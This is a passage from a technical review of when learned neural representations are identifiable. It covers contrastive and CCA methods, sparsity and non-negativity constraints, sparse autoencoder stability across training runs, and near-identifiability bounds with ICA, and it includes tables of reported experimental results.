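| Method | Treatment of whitening | R², simulated data | R², rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | Exact | 99.4% | 97.8% |
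| W-MSE | Exact | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Barlow Twins | Penalty | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| VICReg | Penalty | 14.5% | 22.3% |

Han and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why methods such as Barlow Twins work well in practice. VICReg penalises both low variance and correlated outputs, but its scores are low, which makes this explanation less convincing for penalties in general.

Breaking the assumptions had the predicted effects. When ρ_d was below ρ₁², at least one latent direction was badly wrong, and the error fell quickly to zero once ρ_d exceeded ρ₁². With seven outputs for ten latent variables, the encoders recovered only four directions accurately, whereas three extra outputs did no harm. Recovery deteriorated with 30 or 40 latent variables, although the theorem sets no limit on their number. Reaching an R² of 90% took about 400,000 samples even with ten latent variables.

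### Which assumptions researchers can check

A researcher with real data never sees the true latent variables, which limits what any check can establish.

| Assumption | What the researcher can check |
|---|---|
| Enough varied labels | The rank of the label vectors' differences and of the representation, in one trained network |
| Clusters on a sphere, equally common classes | The class frequencies, and whether labels are ever certain |
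| Independence given an observed variable | Independence of the estimated latent variables, which the model already assumes |
| Gaussian mixture and piecewise affine decoder | Whether such a model fits the data |
| ρ_d > ρ₁² in nonlinear CCA | The correlations between the trained encoders, if the latent variables are Gaussian |

The diversity condition is the easiest to check, but it supports only the weakest conclusion, that networks with the same predictions also agree in their representations.

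Many datasets will fail the check on labels. In the spherical model, κm_c·z lies between −κ and κ, so no class can be more than exp(2κ) times as probable as another, and no image fully determines its label. The model is therefore wrong for any dataset whose labels are certain. For such a dataset, the cross-entropy loss also has no minimum at finite weights, because larger scores always reduce it.

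The condition in nonlinear CCA can be checked from the correlations between the fully trained encoders. If the latent variables are Gaussian, a function that is uncorrelated with all of them can't have a correlation above ρ₁² with any function of the other view, where ρ₁ is the largest canonical correlation. At the optimum, any canonical function with a higher correlation must therefore be linear in the latent variables. So if all the encoders' correlations exceed the square of the largest, every entry is linear. An entry whose correlation is close to that square may be quadratic.

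The assumption that the latent variables are Gaussian is harder to check. Suppose s is Gaussian but the physical quantities behind the images are the cubes of its entries. The same images can be written as a function of either s or the cubes, and nonlinear CCA recovers s up to an affine map. Even a perfect fit shows only that some variables satisfying the assumptions could have produced the data. Determining whether those are the physical variables requires knowledge of how the data arose.

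The theorems also place incompatible conditions on the latent variables. The classification result puts them on a sphere, while Han and colleagues note that nonlinear CCA loses its guarantee when the latent space is spherical or bounded, so a researcher can't cite both results to explain the same latent vector.

### Latent distributions of unknown shape

The choice of latent distribution would matter less if a model could learn it from the data. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study this for p yes-or-no variables, such as answers to the questions in an exam. The probability of "yes" to question j is

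P(xⱼ = 1 | z) = φ(βⱼ + αⱼ·z),

where φ is a known S-shaped function and z might represent a person's abilities. In network terms, this is a decoder with one layer and bias terms βⱼ.

An affine map of z remains undetermined, as in Roeder's theorem with biases. Replacing z with H⁻¹(z − μ) leaves αⱼ·z + βⱼ unchanged if αⱼ becomes Hᵀαⱼ and βⱼ becomes βⱼ + αⱼ·μ. Fixing all the biases at zero would rule out the shift μ (if the αⱼ span the latent space) but not the matrix H. Cui and Xu keep the biases and require z to have mean zero and uncorrelated entries with variance 1, which leaves only a rotation undetermined.

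Beyond that rotation, they prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every choice of weights and biases when the latent distribution is an unrestricted smooth density. A change to the latent distribution can offset any sufficiently small change to the parameters, leaving the probability of every answer pattern the same. This is possible because p questions have 2ᵖ answer patterns, so even unlimited data determine only 2ᵖ − 1 numbers, while a distribution can vary in infinitely many ways. Fixing the distribution's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments doesn't restore identifiability.

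However, the parameters can't move far. If they are bounded and the latent distribution has no heavy tails, the largest possible difference between two equivalent sets of parameters, ignoring rotations, is at most

C exp(−c(log p)²)

for large p, where C and c are positive constants. This shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. Intuitively, many answers reveal a person's z almost exactly, which leaves the latent distribution little room to compensate. In a simulation with one latent variable and six questions, the weights could change by a factor of only about 1 ± 10⁻³⁴ before the answer probabilities changed. The ambiguity was larger with three latent variables. The latent distribution itself is less certain, with an ambiguity of order 1/√p.

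Cui and Xu argue that auxiliary variables and mixture priors can be hard to justify in practice. Their alternative is to accept that exact identifiability fails and measure how much ambiguity remains. So far, this works only because the decoder is so simple. A decoder that can be any nonlinear function can undo a complete scrambling of the latent variables, so the ambiguity doesn't shrink however many variables the researcher observes.

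## Non-negativity and sparsity as ways to fix individual latent dimensions

Even when a theorem determines a representation up to an invertible linear map, each unit may still respond to a mixture of several variables. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic. But both groups find selective units too, such as a human neuron that fires for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. One possible explanation is that activations satisfy constraints that most linear maps would violate.

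### Rotating non-negative data

A biological neuron can't have a negative firing rate, and a ReLU can't output a negative number. Suppose two such units produce the vector (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Rotating the representation by an angle θ turns these into

(cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ).

The first vector has no negative entries when θ is between 0 and 90 degrees, and the second has none when θ is between −90 and 0 degrees. Only θ = 0 satisfies both conditions. If we also allow reflections, the only other transformation that keeps both vectors non-negative is the one that swaps the units.

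In two dimensions, non-negativity fixes the latent dimensions only if the data come close to both axes. If every vector lies between 20 and 70 degrees from the first axis, we can rotate the representation by up to 20 degrees in either direction without making any entry negative.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extend the argument to any number of neurons. They study populations that encode information while keeping activity and connection weights as small as possible. In many such problems, the quantity being minimized depends only on the dot products between the population's responses to different stimuli. Rotating the responses preserves these dot products, so a rotated optimal population is also optimal, as long as no activity becomes negative.

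Let μ be the population's mean response. Draw an ellipsoid around it,

(x − μ)ᵀF⁻¹(x − μ) = 1, with Fᵢᵢ = μᵢ²,

which just touches zero activity for every neuron. F must be positive definite, but its off-diagonal entries, which tilt the ellipsoid, are free. Now take the convex hull of the responses, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if the hull contains such an ellipsoid for some tilt, and the two boundaries touch only along the axis directions, then every optimal population contains the same neurons in some order.

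To see why, let a neuron in the rotated population compute o·x, where o is a row of the rotation matrix. Its lowest value on the ellipsoid is o·μ − √(oᵀFo). This can't be negative, so (o·μ)² must be at least oᵀFo. Summing over all the rows gives ‖μ‖² on the left and the sum of F's diagonal entries, also ‖μ‖², on the right. The two sides must therefore be equal for every row, so each rotated neuron's lowest value on the ellipsoid is also zero. By the second condition, only the original axes allow this.

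The condition is sufficient but, as stated, not quite necessary, although Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that it may be. The two vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) allow only a swap, but their hull is a line segment, which can't contain an ellipse.

They apply the condition to tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with a stimulus. Two place cells, neurons that each fire at a particular location, satisfy the condition if their locations are well separated. If the locations overlap too much, a rotation can produce two different tuning curves with the same dot products. Grid cells fire at the points of a regular lattice, and their modules have different lattice spacings. Two grid cells from different modules satisfy the condition unless one lattice frequency is close to a whole multiple of the other. This could explain why each module has its own neurons.

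### How wide the representation must be

A classifier's latent variables can be transformed in more ways than by rotation, and non-negativity alone doesn't rule out these other transformations. If two units encode non-negative variables z₁ and z₂, we can replace them with units for z₁ + z₂ and z₂, which are also never negative. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) therefore adds assumptions, which depend on whether the labels cause the latent variables or the latent variables cause the labels.

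| | Labels cause latent variables | Latent variables cause labels |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Someone thinks of a digit, then draws it | Someone looks at an image, then labels it |
| Distribution of the n latent variables | Independent exponentials, with rates that depend on the label | Any, but sparse for the stronger result |
| Effective dimensions n′ | n | n or fewer |
| How to find individual variables | Non-negative units and low energy | Sparse decoding of the representation |

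In both cases, a fixed invertible function turns the latent vector z into the input, and the true label probabilities are the softmax of a linear function of z. The number of effective dimensions, n′, is the number of independent directions of z that affect these probabilities. For example, an image may have 16 latent variables but label probabilities that depend on only eight independent linear combinations of them, so n′ = 8.

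If the representation has m ≥ n′ units, the argument for linear identifiability applies, and the part of the optimal representation that the head uses is a linear function of z. Any part that the head does not use can still be arbitrary.

Zhou and Klindt prove that if m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is nonlinear in z, apart from special cases. A linear encoder with too few units gives the same representation to every latent vector along a line, even though the label probabilities vary along that line. At an optimum, each representation must be the best one for its own input, given the head. A single representation can be best for the whole line only if the head has the same weights for every label. Such a head predicts equal probabilities for every input, which even a linear encoder can improve on.

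They tested this threshold with eight effective dimensions, 64 classes and representations of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units. With 2, 4 or 6 units, a nonlinear encoder predicted the label probabilities better than a linear one. With 8 or 10, both were almost perfect. The result was the same for exponential, Gaussian and spherical latent variables. However, the encoders received z itself as input, so this experiment didn't test whether a network can undo an unknown nonlinear function.

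### One latent variable per neuron

When the labels cause the latent variables and m = n, a constraint on energy, the average squared activation, can separate the variables. Rescaling the representation could make its energy arbitrarily small, so Zhou and Klindt fix the total variance of the units within classes. They prove that among the non-negative representations that predict the labels optimally, the one with the least energy has exactly one latent variable per unit, up to order and positive scale.

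For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that encodes only z₁ has energy 2, its variance plus its squared mean. A unit that encodes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its energy is 3. Mixing non-negative variables with positive weights always raises the mean in this way. Negative weights could cancel the increase, but they would make some activations negative.

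In simulations with five latent variables and a nonlinear function between z and the input, every network recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map. Without weight decay, only the combination of exponential variables and ReLU output units moved towards one variable per unit, and it did so slowly. Within a million training steps, just 3 of 10 runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 between variables and their matched units. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did, typically after about 130,000 steps. Zhou and Klindt then changed one assumption at a time:

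| Change to the setting with weight decay | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Linear output units | 0.968 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between latent variables | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential variables | 0.668 |
| Class-dependent entropy, head without biases | 0.662 |
| Class-dependent entropy, head with biases | 0.962 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 0.770 |
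| 50% of signs flipped | 0.049 |

Biases make individual variables easier to recover here. The theorem assumes that the latent variables have the same entropy (a measure of spread) in every class. If the entropy differs between classes, or some classes are more common than others, the log odds contain a constant for each class. Without biases to supply that constant, the units mix variables.

The result for linear output units is surprising because non-negative activations are central to the proof, yet with weight decay the network learned nearly separate variables without them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives sufficient conditions, but in this experiment non-negative latent variables mattered more than non-negative units. The score for 50% flipped signs is very low because the labels then carry no information about the signs, so encoding the signs wouldn't help the network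 predict the labels.

### The spark condition

When the latent variables cause the labels, n may exceed n′. The representation then has the form Az, where A has more columns than independent rows. No linear decoder can recover z, but z may still be recoverable if it is sparse, meaning that at most k of its entries are non-zero. Recovering sparse vectors from fewer measurements than they have entries is called compressed sensing.

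The requirement on A is the spark condition. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, one more than the Kruskal rank used for polynomial networks. If the spark exceeds 2k, then

Az = Az′ implies z = z′, for all k-sparse z and z′.

The reason is that z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, and no combination of so few columns can cancel.

Suppose the matrix has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds for k = 1. If only one of the three latent variables is active, two measurements are enough to identify it. For instance, the measurements (2, 2) can come only from the third variable with value 2. If two variables can be active, the same measurements can also come from the first and second, each with value 2.

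Zhou and Klindt show that an optimally trained classifier preserves the spark condition, because the matrix A it learns maps exactly the same vectors to zero as the true matrix behind the labels. If the true matrix can distinguish all k-sparse latent vectors, so can the representation.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 latent variables, eight effective dimensions and one to three active variables. Ordinary linear regression explained about half the variance of z, as expected with half as many measurements as variables. A sparse decoder that was given A recovered z almost perfectly. But interpretability researchers don't know A, so sparse autoencoders have to learn it along with the sparse vectors, which is the hardest step. When Zhou and Klindt learned both, the average correlation was about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly lower with more.

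### Matching units across networks and brains

If two systems have recovered the same latent variables, a unit that encodes one variable should have a counterpart in the other system. Zhou and Klindt scored each unit's interpretability by how similar the inputs that activate it are, then measured its strongest correlation with any unit in another system. More interpretable units had closer counterparts in all 12 ordered pairs of four image networks. The pattern was weaker in three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama) tested on 100,000 common words.

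They also used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an object-recognition area, of two macaques that viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and closeness of the best match was 0.158 across 110 neurons in one animal (p = 0.099) and 0.135 across 58 neurons in the other (p = 0.31). Neither is significant at the 5% level. Even the clearer results for image networks are only indirect evidence for the theorems. A unit that responds to something simple, such as green images, would probably score high on both measures whether or not green is one of the variables that generated the data.

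### Why a sparse dictionary can be unique

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ Dz + b, with only a few non-zero entries in z.

The columns of D are called features, and together they form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as x has entries. An encoder computes z from x, and the popular TopK version keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The bias b centres the data, as in PCA.

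Without a limit on z, infinitely many dictionaries would fit the data equally well. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that sparsity can remove this ambiguity when the data are exactly Dz, with k-sparse z and no bias. If D satisfies the spark condition and the data are varied enough, every other k-sparse description with a dictionary of the same size has the same features, up to order and scale.

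When k = 1, every data point lies on a line through the origin along one of the features, so any other dictionary needs one feature on each line. When k = 2, the data lie on planes, each spanned by two features. Two planes that share a feature normally meet only in that feature's line, so the features can be found from where the planes intersect.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends this to noisy data, where the error in the recovered features grows in proportion to the noise. Its theorem also guarantees that some of the features are recovered if the assumed dictionary is slightly too large. Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition if x has at least 2k entries, but checking whether a particular one does is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

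The theorems require an enormous amount of data. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active features, which is about 10⁹⁸ samples for a modest SAE with 4,096 features and k = 40. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an SAE trained on a few hundred million samples, although far fewer than 10⁹⁸ may be enough in practice.

### How much dictionaries differ between training runs

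*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found large differences between TopK SAEs that had larger dictionaries and were trained from different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in another run. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

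Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Three other types of SAE were more stable but, at similar sparsity, reconstructed the activations less well:

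| Type of SAE (average active features) | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (64) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (64) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of activations (62) | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features, an idea close to nested dropout. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch of inputs instead of per input, had almost the same stability and reconstruction as TopK.

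More training improves stability only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable. Both studies found that allowing more active features reduces stability. This is consistent with the spark condition, which is harder to satisfy when k is larger.

The unstable features were rarer and often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but they spanned a similar subspace each time, so they were not random.

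Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, placed 20 of them in a single plane, and activated eight at a time. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The spark condition explains the difference. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, whereas uniqueness with eight active features requires a spark above 16. Overlapping features can therefore cause this kind of instability, but they may not cause all of it in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the training loss, which could make runs differ even if the best dictionary were unique.

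A dictionary can be made more stable with little loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several training runs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs first.

### Changing the sparse autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for more than a stable dictionary. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if repeated training gives almost the same features and almost the same codes z, up to order and sign. A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. If four features lie in one plane, for example, a point in the plane can be a combination of the first two or of the last two, with the same reconstruction. They make three changes to the TopK SAE:

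- Codes may be negative. A standard SAE often needs two opposite features for one direction, such as "warmer" and "colder", where a signed code needs one.
- A penalty pushes features that are active together towards being perpendicular. The aim is to keep ‖Dz‖² between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for a small δ. The spark condition requires only that Dz not be zero, which is too weak when reconstructions contain errors.
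- The encoder refines its code in five steps, because a single linear step followed by TopK may be unable to find the best sparse code.

The second requirement, the restricted isometry property, normally applies to every possible combination of features. Nelson and colleagues apply it only to the combinations that occur in pairs of actual codes, which makes it measurable. They prove that two SAEs with this property and a low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, if the active features and their values vary enough. After the paper was accepted, they translated the proofs into Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that one assumption about this variation was too weak, so the current version uses a stronger one.

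The table shows the effect of adding the changes one at a time. Each cell gives the reconstruction error, then the overlap between two runs. For a given input, the overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Model | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.447, 11.3% | 0.166, 39.8% | 0.217, 51.9% |
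| With negative codes | 0.318, 48.7% | 0.177, 63.1% | 0.235, 52.4% |
| With the penalty as well | 0.318, 48.7% | 0.179, 52.6% | 0.237, 58.5% |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.001, 99.7% | 0.148, 37.5% | 0.191, 35.6% |

The full model is almost perfect on synthetic data, but the new models have an advantage in that test because the true codes included negative values, which a standard TopK SAE can't represent. When the true features were clustered, and therefore more alike, the overlap fell to 87.3%.

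On real activations, no version improved both consistency and reconstruction. Negative codes and the penalty made the active features more consistent but slightly increased the reconstruction error. The five-step encoder reconstructed best and had the least overlap. For Pythia, negative codes alone gave the most stable result, and adding the penalty made it less stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from the difficulty of training.

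In an SAE, sparsity already rules out most rotations, because a rotated sparse code is usually dense. Non-negativity then adds little, and it forces the dictionary to contain opposite features. Allowing negative codes therefore helps here, even though non-negativity ruled out rotations earlier.

### Features that are neither sparse nor independent

All these results depend on assumptions about the features, which may not hold for the true features of a language model. Some of the assumptions are more doubtful than others.

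Independence seems to be the least important assumption. Zhou and Klindt assume it in their proof, but a correlation of 0.5 hardly affected their simulation results. Dorrell and colleagues need neither independence nor sparsity. They study an autoencoder with non-negative hidden units and penalties on activity and weights, applied to a linear mixture of hidden sources. They prove that each hidden unit encodes at most one source, and every source has a unit that encodes it, if and only if the convex hull of the sources contains a certain ellipsoid. The ellipsoid depends on how the sources correlate and mix. Roughly, the condition requires the sources to reach enough combinations of extreme values, even if they do so rarely.

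This result needs bias terms. If the data have mean zero, every hidden unit without a bias also has mean zero. A non-negative unit with mean zero must always be zero, so without biases the units couldn't encode anything. A bias can shift each unit's source so that its lowest value is zero.

Lack of sparsity can still cause a single variable to occupy more than one neuron. Dorrell and colleagues consider a non-negative variable I and neurons that may respond to it nonlinearly. The cheapest code uses a single type of neuron if

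P(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²),

and otherwise splits the variable between neurons that respond to high values and neurons that respond to low ones. A variable that is either 0 or 1 needs only one type if it is 1 less than half the time.

Dependence between features does more harm to sparse dictionaries when one feature always accompanies another. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires that, for every feature, two inputs can share that feature and no other. This is impossible for "dog" if it is never active without "animal". A sparse code can then use one fewer nonzero entry by adding the animal direction to the "dog" feature, which leaves "animal" inactive whenever a dog appears. Paulo and Belrose describe reports of a similar effect, in which a feature for words that start with L fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature takes its place. They found no sign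 of this in their own SAEs, but the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

An SAE also returns sparse codes whether or not the network uses sparse features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared in other runs. Comparing runs can therefore identify some dictionaries that have no basis in the data. It can't show that the stable features are the true ones, and Zhou and Klindt wonder whether any amount of data could establish that a true sparse generating process exists.

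Finally, some features may not be single directions. A compass heading, for example, takes two numbers to represent continuously, and the headings form a circle that looks the same after any rotation. An SAE can cover that circle with different sets of directions in different runs, none better than the others. Bhalla and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, expect SAEs to vary between runs for this reason. The plane containing the circle can still be reproducible even though no axis within it is, as with principal components of equal variance.

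## Whether trained networks reach the representations the theorems predict

The uniqueness theorems compare networks that have reached an exact optimum with unlimited data. Real training uses a finite dataset and stops before reaching an optimum, so the theorems apply to trained networks only if nearly optimal networks have nearly equivalent representations. Roeder and colleagues expected better architectures and larger datasets to bring representations closer to a stable set of optima, so that people would in principle need to train an identifiable model only once. Later work has found that whether nearly optimal networks have nearly equivalent representations depends heavily on how one measures "nearly optimal".

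### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

The usual measure of how much two predictors differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, it is the sum over labels of p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities that the two networks give a label. The divergence between the networks is the average of this sum over inputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that if a softmax head has no biases and there are more labels than latent dimensions, two networks can have an arbitrarily small divergence even though no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

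Their construction changes only the probabilities of unlikely labels. A small version has two latent entries and four equally common labels. Each image's representation is a unit vector in its label's direction, and the head's label vectors have the same directions but length s.

| Label | Direction in the first network | Direction in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
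| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In both networks, the correct label scores s, the two neighbouring labels score 0, and the opposite label scores −s. The networks therefore always give the correct label the same probability. They differ only in which wrong label is least likely, which for a cat is "truck" in the first network and "dog" in the second. No linear map connects the two representations, because cats and trucks point in opposite directions in one network and at right angles in the other. The best linear map explains only half the variance, whatever the value of s.

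| Length s | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Root mean squared difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

The divergence approaches zero as s grows, because the labels on which the networks disagree become too improbable to affect it. Longer training wouldn't favour either network, since they have the same loss at every s. A penalty on squared weights wouldn't either, because their label vectors have the same lengths. In a simulation of this kind by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label vectors grew from length 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

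They found a similar rearrangement in two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs from different seeds, again with two latent entries. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55, although the test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18. However, the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. Like the Waterbirds networks, these two show that networks can perform equally well with different representations. The stronger claim, that representations can differ even when predictions are nearly equal, rests on constructed examples.

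### Distances that count unlikely labels

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that does guarantee similar representations, the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares log probabilities, so a label with a probability of one in a million counts as much as the most likely one. For each label, they divide the log probability by the standard deviation of that label's log odds against a reference label. They subtract the same quantity for the other network and measure how much the difference varies between inputs. They also repeat the calculation after swapping the roles of labels and inputs. The distance is the largest variation found for any label, or for any input in a set. Two more terms with very small weights ensure that only identical distributions have distance zero.

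If this distance is at most ε and the representation has k entries, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2kε, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2k), which is 0.25 for two entries and 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound was uninformative for them. Nielsen and colleagues think a tighter bound is possible.

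*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the scores that enter the softmax. The last column of the table above shows this distance, which grows while the KL divergence shrinks.

Cross-entropy training does little to reduce either distance directly, because an error in a label's log probability affects the loss roughly in proportion to the label's probability. If trained networks do agree, something else must contribute, and Nielsen and colleagues tested whether width does. Their networks assigned points in a plane to 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, each made up of two opposite slices of a circle. The hidden layers had 16 to 256 units, and the representation always had two entries. They trained networks from 20 seeds per setting and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, both the distance between distributions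 and the dissimilarity of representations fell on average and varied less between pairs of networks. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues saw in wider contrastive networks, but the data are very simple and the experiment doesn't show why width helps.

Some other training objectives come with better guarantees. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a method that trains the representations of two related inputs to agree while keeping them whitened. Suppose the true latent variables are Gaussian, with correlation ρ between the two inputs. If the agreement loss is within δ of its minimum and the whitening error is at most ε, there is a rotation Q for which the mean squared error satisfies

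E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

The factor ρ(1 − ρ) equals ρ − ρ², the gap in correlation between linear and quadratic functions that also matters in nonlinear CCA. This gap shrinks as ρ approaches 1, so the bound loosens. With perfect whitening and δ = 0.018, the bound is 0.11 when ρ is 0.9 and 1.74 when ρ is 0.99. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for models that predict the next state of a system from an action. There, the error bound is proportional to the excess loss divided by a similar gap.

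### Near-identifiability

Roeder's theorem covers only the last layer, which is connected to the output by a linear step. A representation in the middle of a network passes through nonlinear layers, which might undo a nonlinear distortion. In their paper on statistical and structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues limit this effect by bounding how much the later layers can change distances.

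Call everything up to the chosen layer the encoder h and everything after it the decoder g. Suppose that g stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and that all optimal networks compute the same outputs, so that g(h(x)) = g′(h′(x)). We can then convert h′ into h by applying g′ and reversing g. Together, these two steps change small distances by a factor of at most

(1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L².

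A map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rotation and a shift. The error that remains after the best such map is at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on L. If L is zero, only a rotation and a shift remain free. Otherwise the square root makes the bound large even for mild distortion, since √(2L + L²) is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1. The condition also rules out Sevetlidis's construction, because a head that ignores a latent entry shrinks some distances to zero.

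The result applies to intermediate layers of classifiers and language models as well as to autoencoders. "Near" refers to the tolerance ε, which limits how much two exact optima can differ. Nelson and colleagues leave finite data and imperfect optimisation to future work. They accept that L is hard to measure, but argue that it may be small because weight decay, residual connections and some kinds of normalisation tend to make layers preserve distances.

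Their last step removes the rotation by whitening the representation and applying ICA. If two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, the transformed versions agree up to order and sign with error Kε + K′ε². The constants depend on the variances of the representation and on how sharply the ICA objective peaks. For a Gaussian representation the objective has no peak, so the guarantee fails.

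ICA can make a representation repeatable even if the data didn't come from independent sources. But recovering the true variables requires them to be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that generated the data to nearly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black image meets the last condition, since a small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

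### Tests on autoencoders and pre-trained networks

Nelson and colleagues first varied the distortion directly. They trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent entries on MNIST digits, using weight matrices that preserve lengths and an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by a constant α. The network is linear when α = 1 and a ReLU network when α = 0. After they excluded 11 of 60 runs for poor reconstruction, the mismatch between paired representations fell towards zero as the decoder came closer to preserving distances. The result at α = 1 was predictable, because a linear autoencoder whose decoder preserves lengths is normally unique up to rotation, so the results for α between 0 and 1 are more informative.

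They then compared pairs of larger networks. Each number in the table is the average error after the best alignment of the given type, divided by the largest distance between any two representations.

| Pair | Reordering and sign changes only | ICA, then reordering and sign changes | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
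| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

A masked autoencoder reconstructs hidden parts of an image. The rigid maps here include an overall change of scale. ICA helped in every pair, although it finds each network's axes without using the other network. It achieved between 25% and 59% of the improvement from the best rigid map, which uses both networks.

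The table matches the theory only loosely, although Nelson and colleagues read it as support. The theory predicts a linear relation for the language models, but their linear error is among the larger ones. It predicts a nearly rigid relation for the masked autoencoders, but a general linear map gives only half or a third of the error of a rigid map, which suggests that their decoders stretch some directions more than others. The errors are also hard to judge in absolute terms, because they are divided by a distance that a single unusual input can inflate, and because the maps were fitted and scored on the same data.

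In a third experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA recovers the true variables. They trained ordinary autoencoders on three sets of rendered images and one set of robot-arm photographs (MPI3D), then applied ICA to the representations. The scores below measure modularity, the degree to which each latent entry carries information about only one true variable.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
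|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger penalty | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete latent values | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

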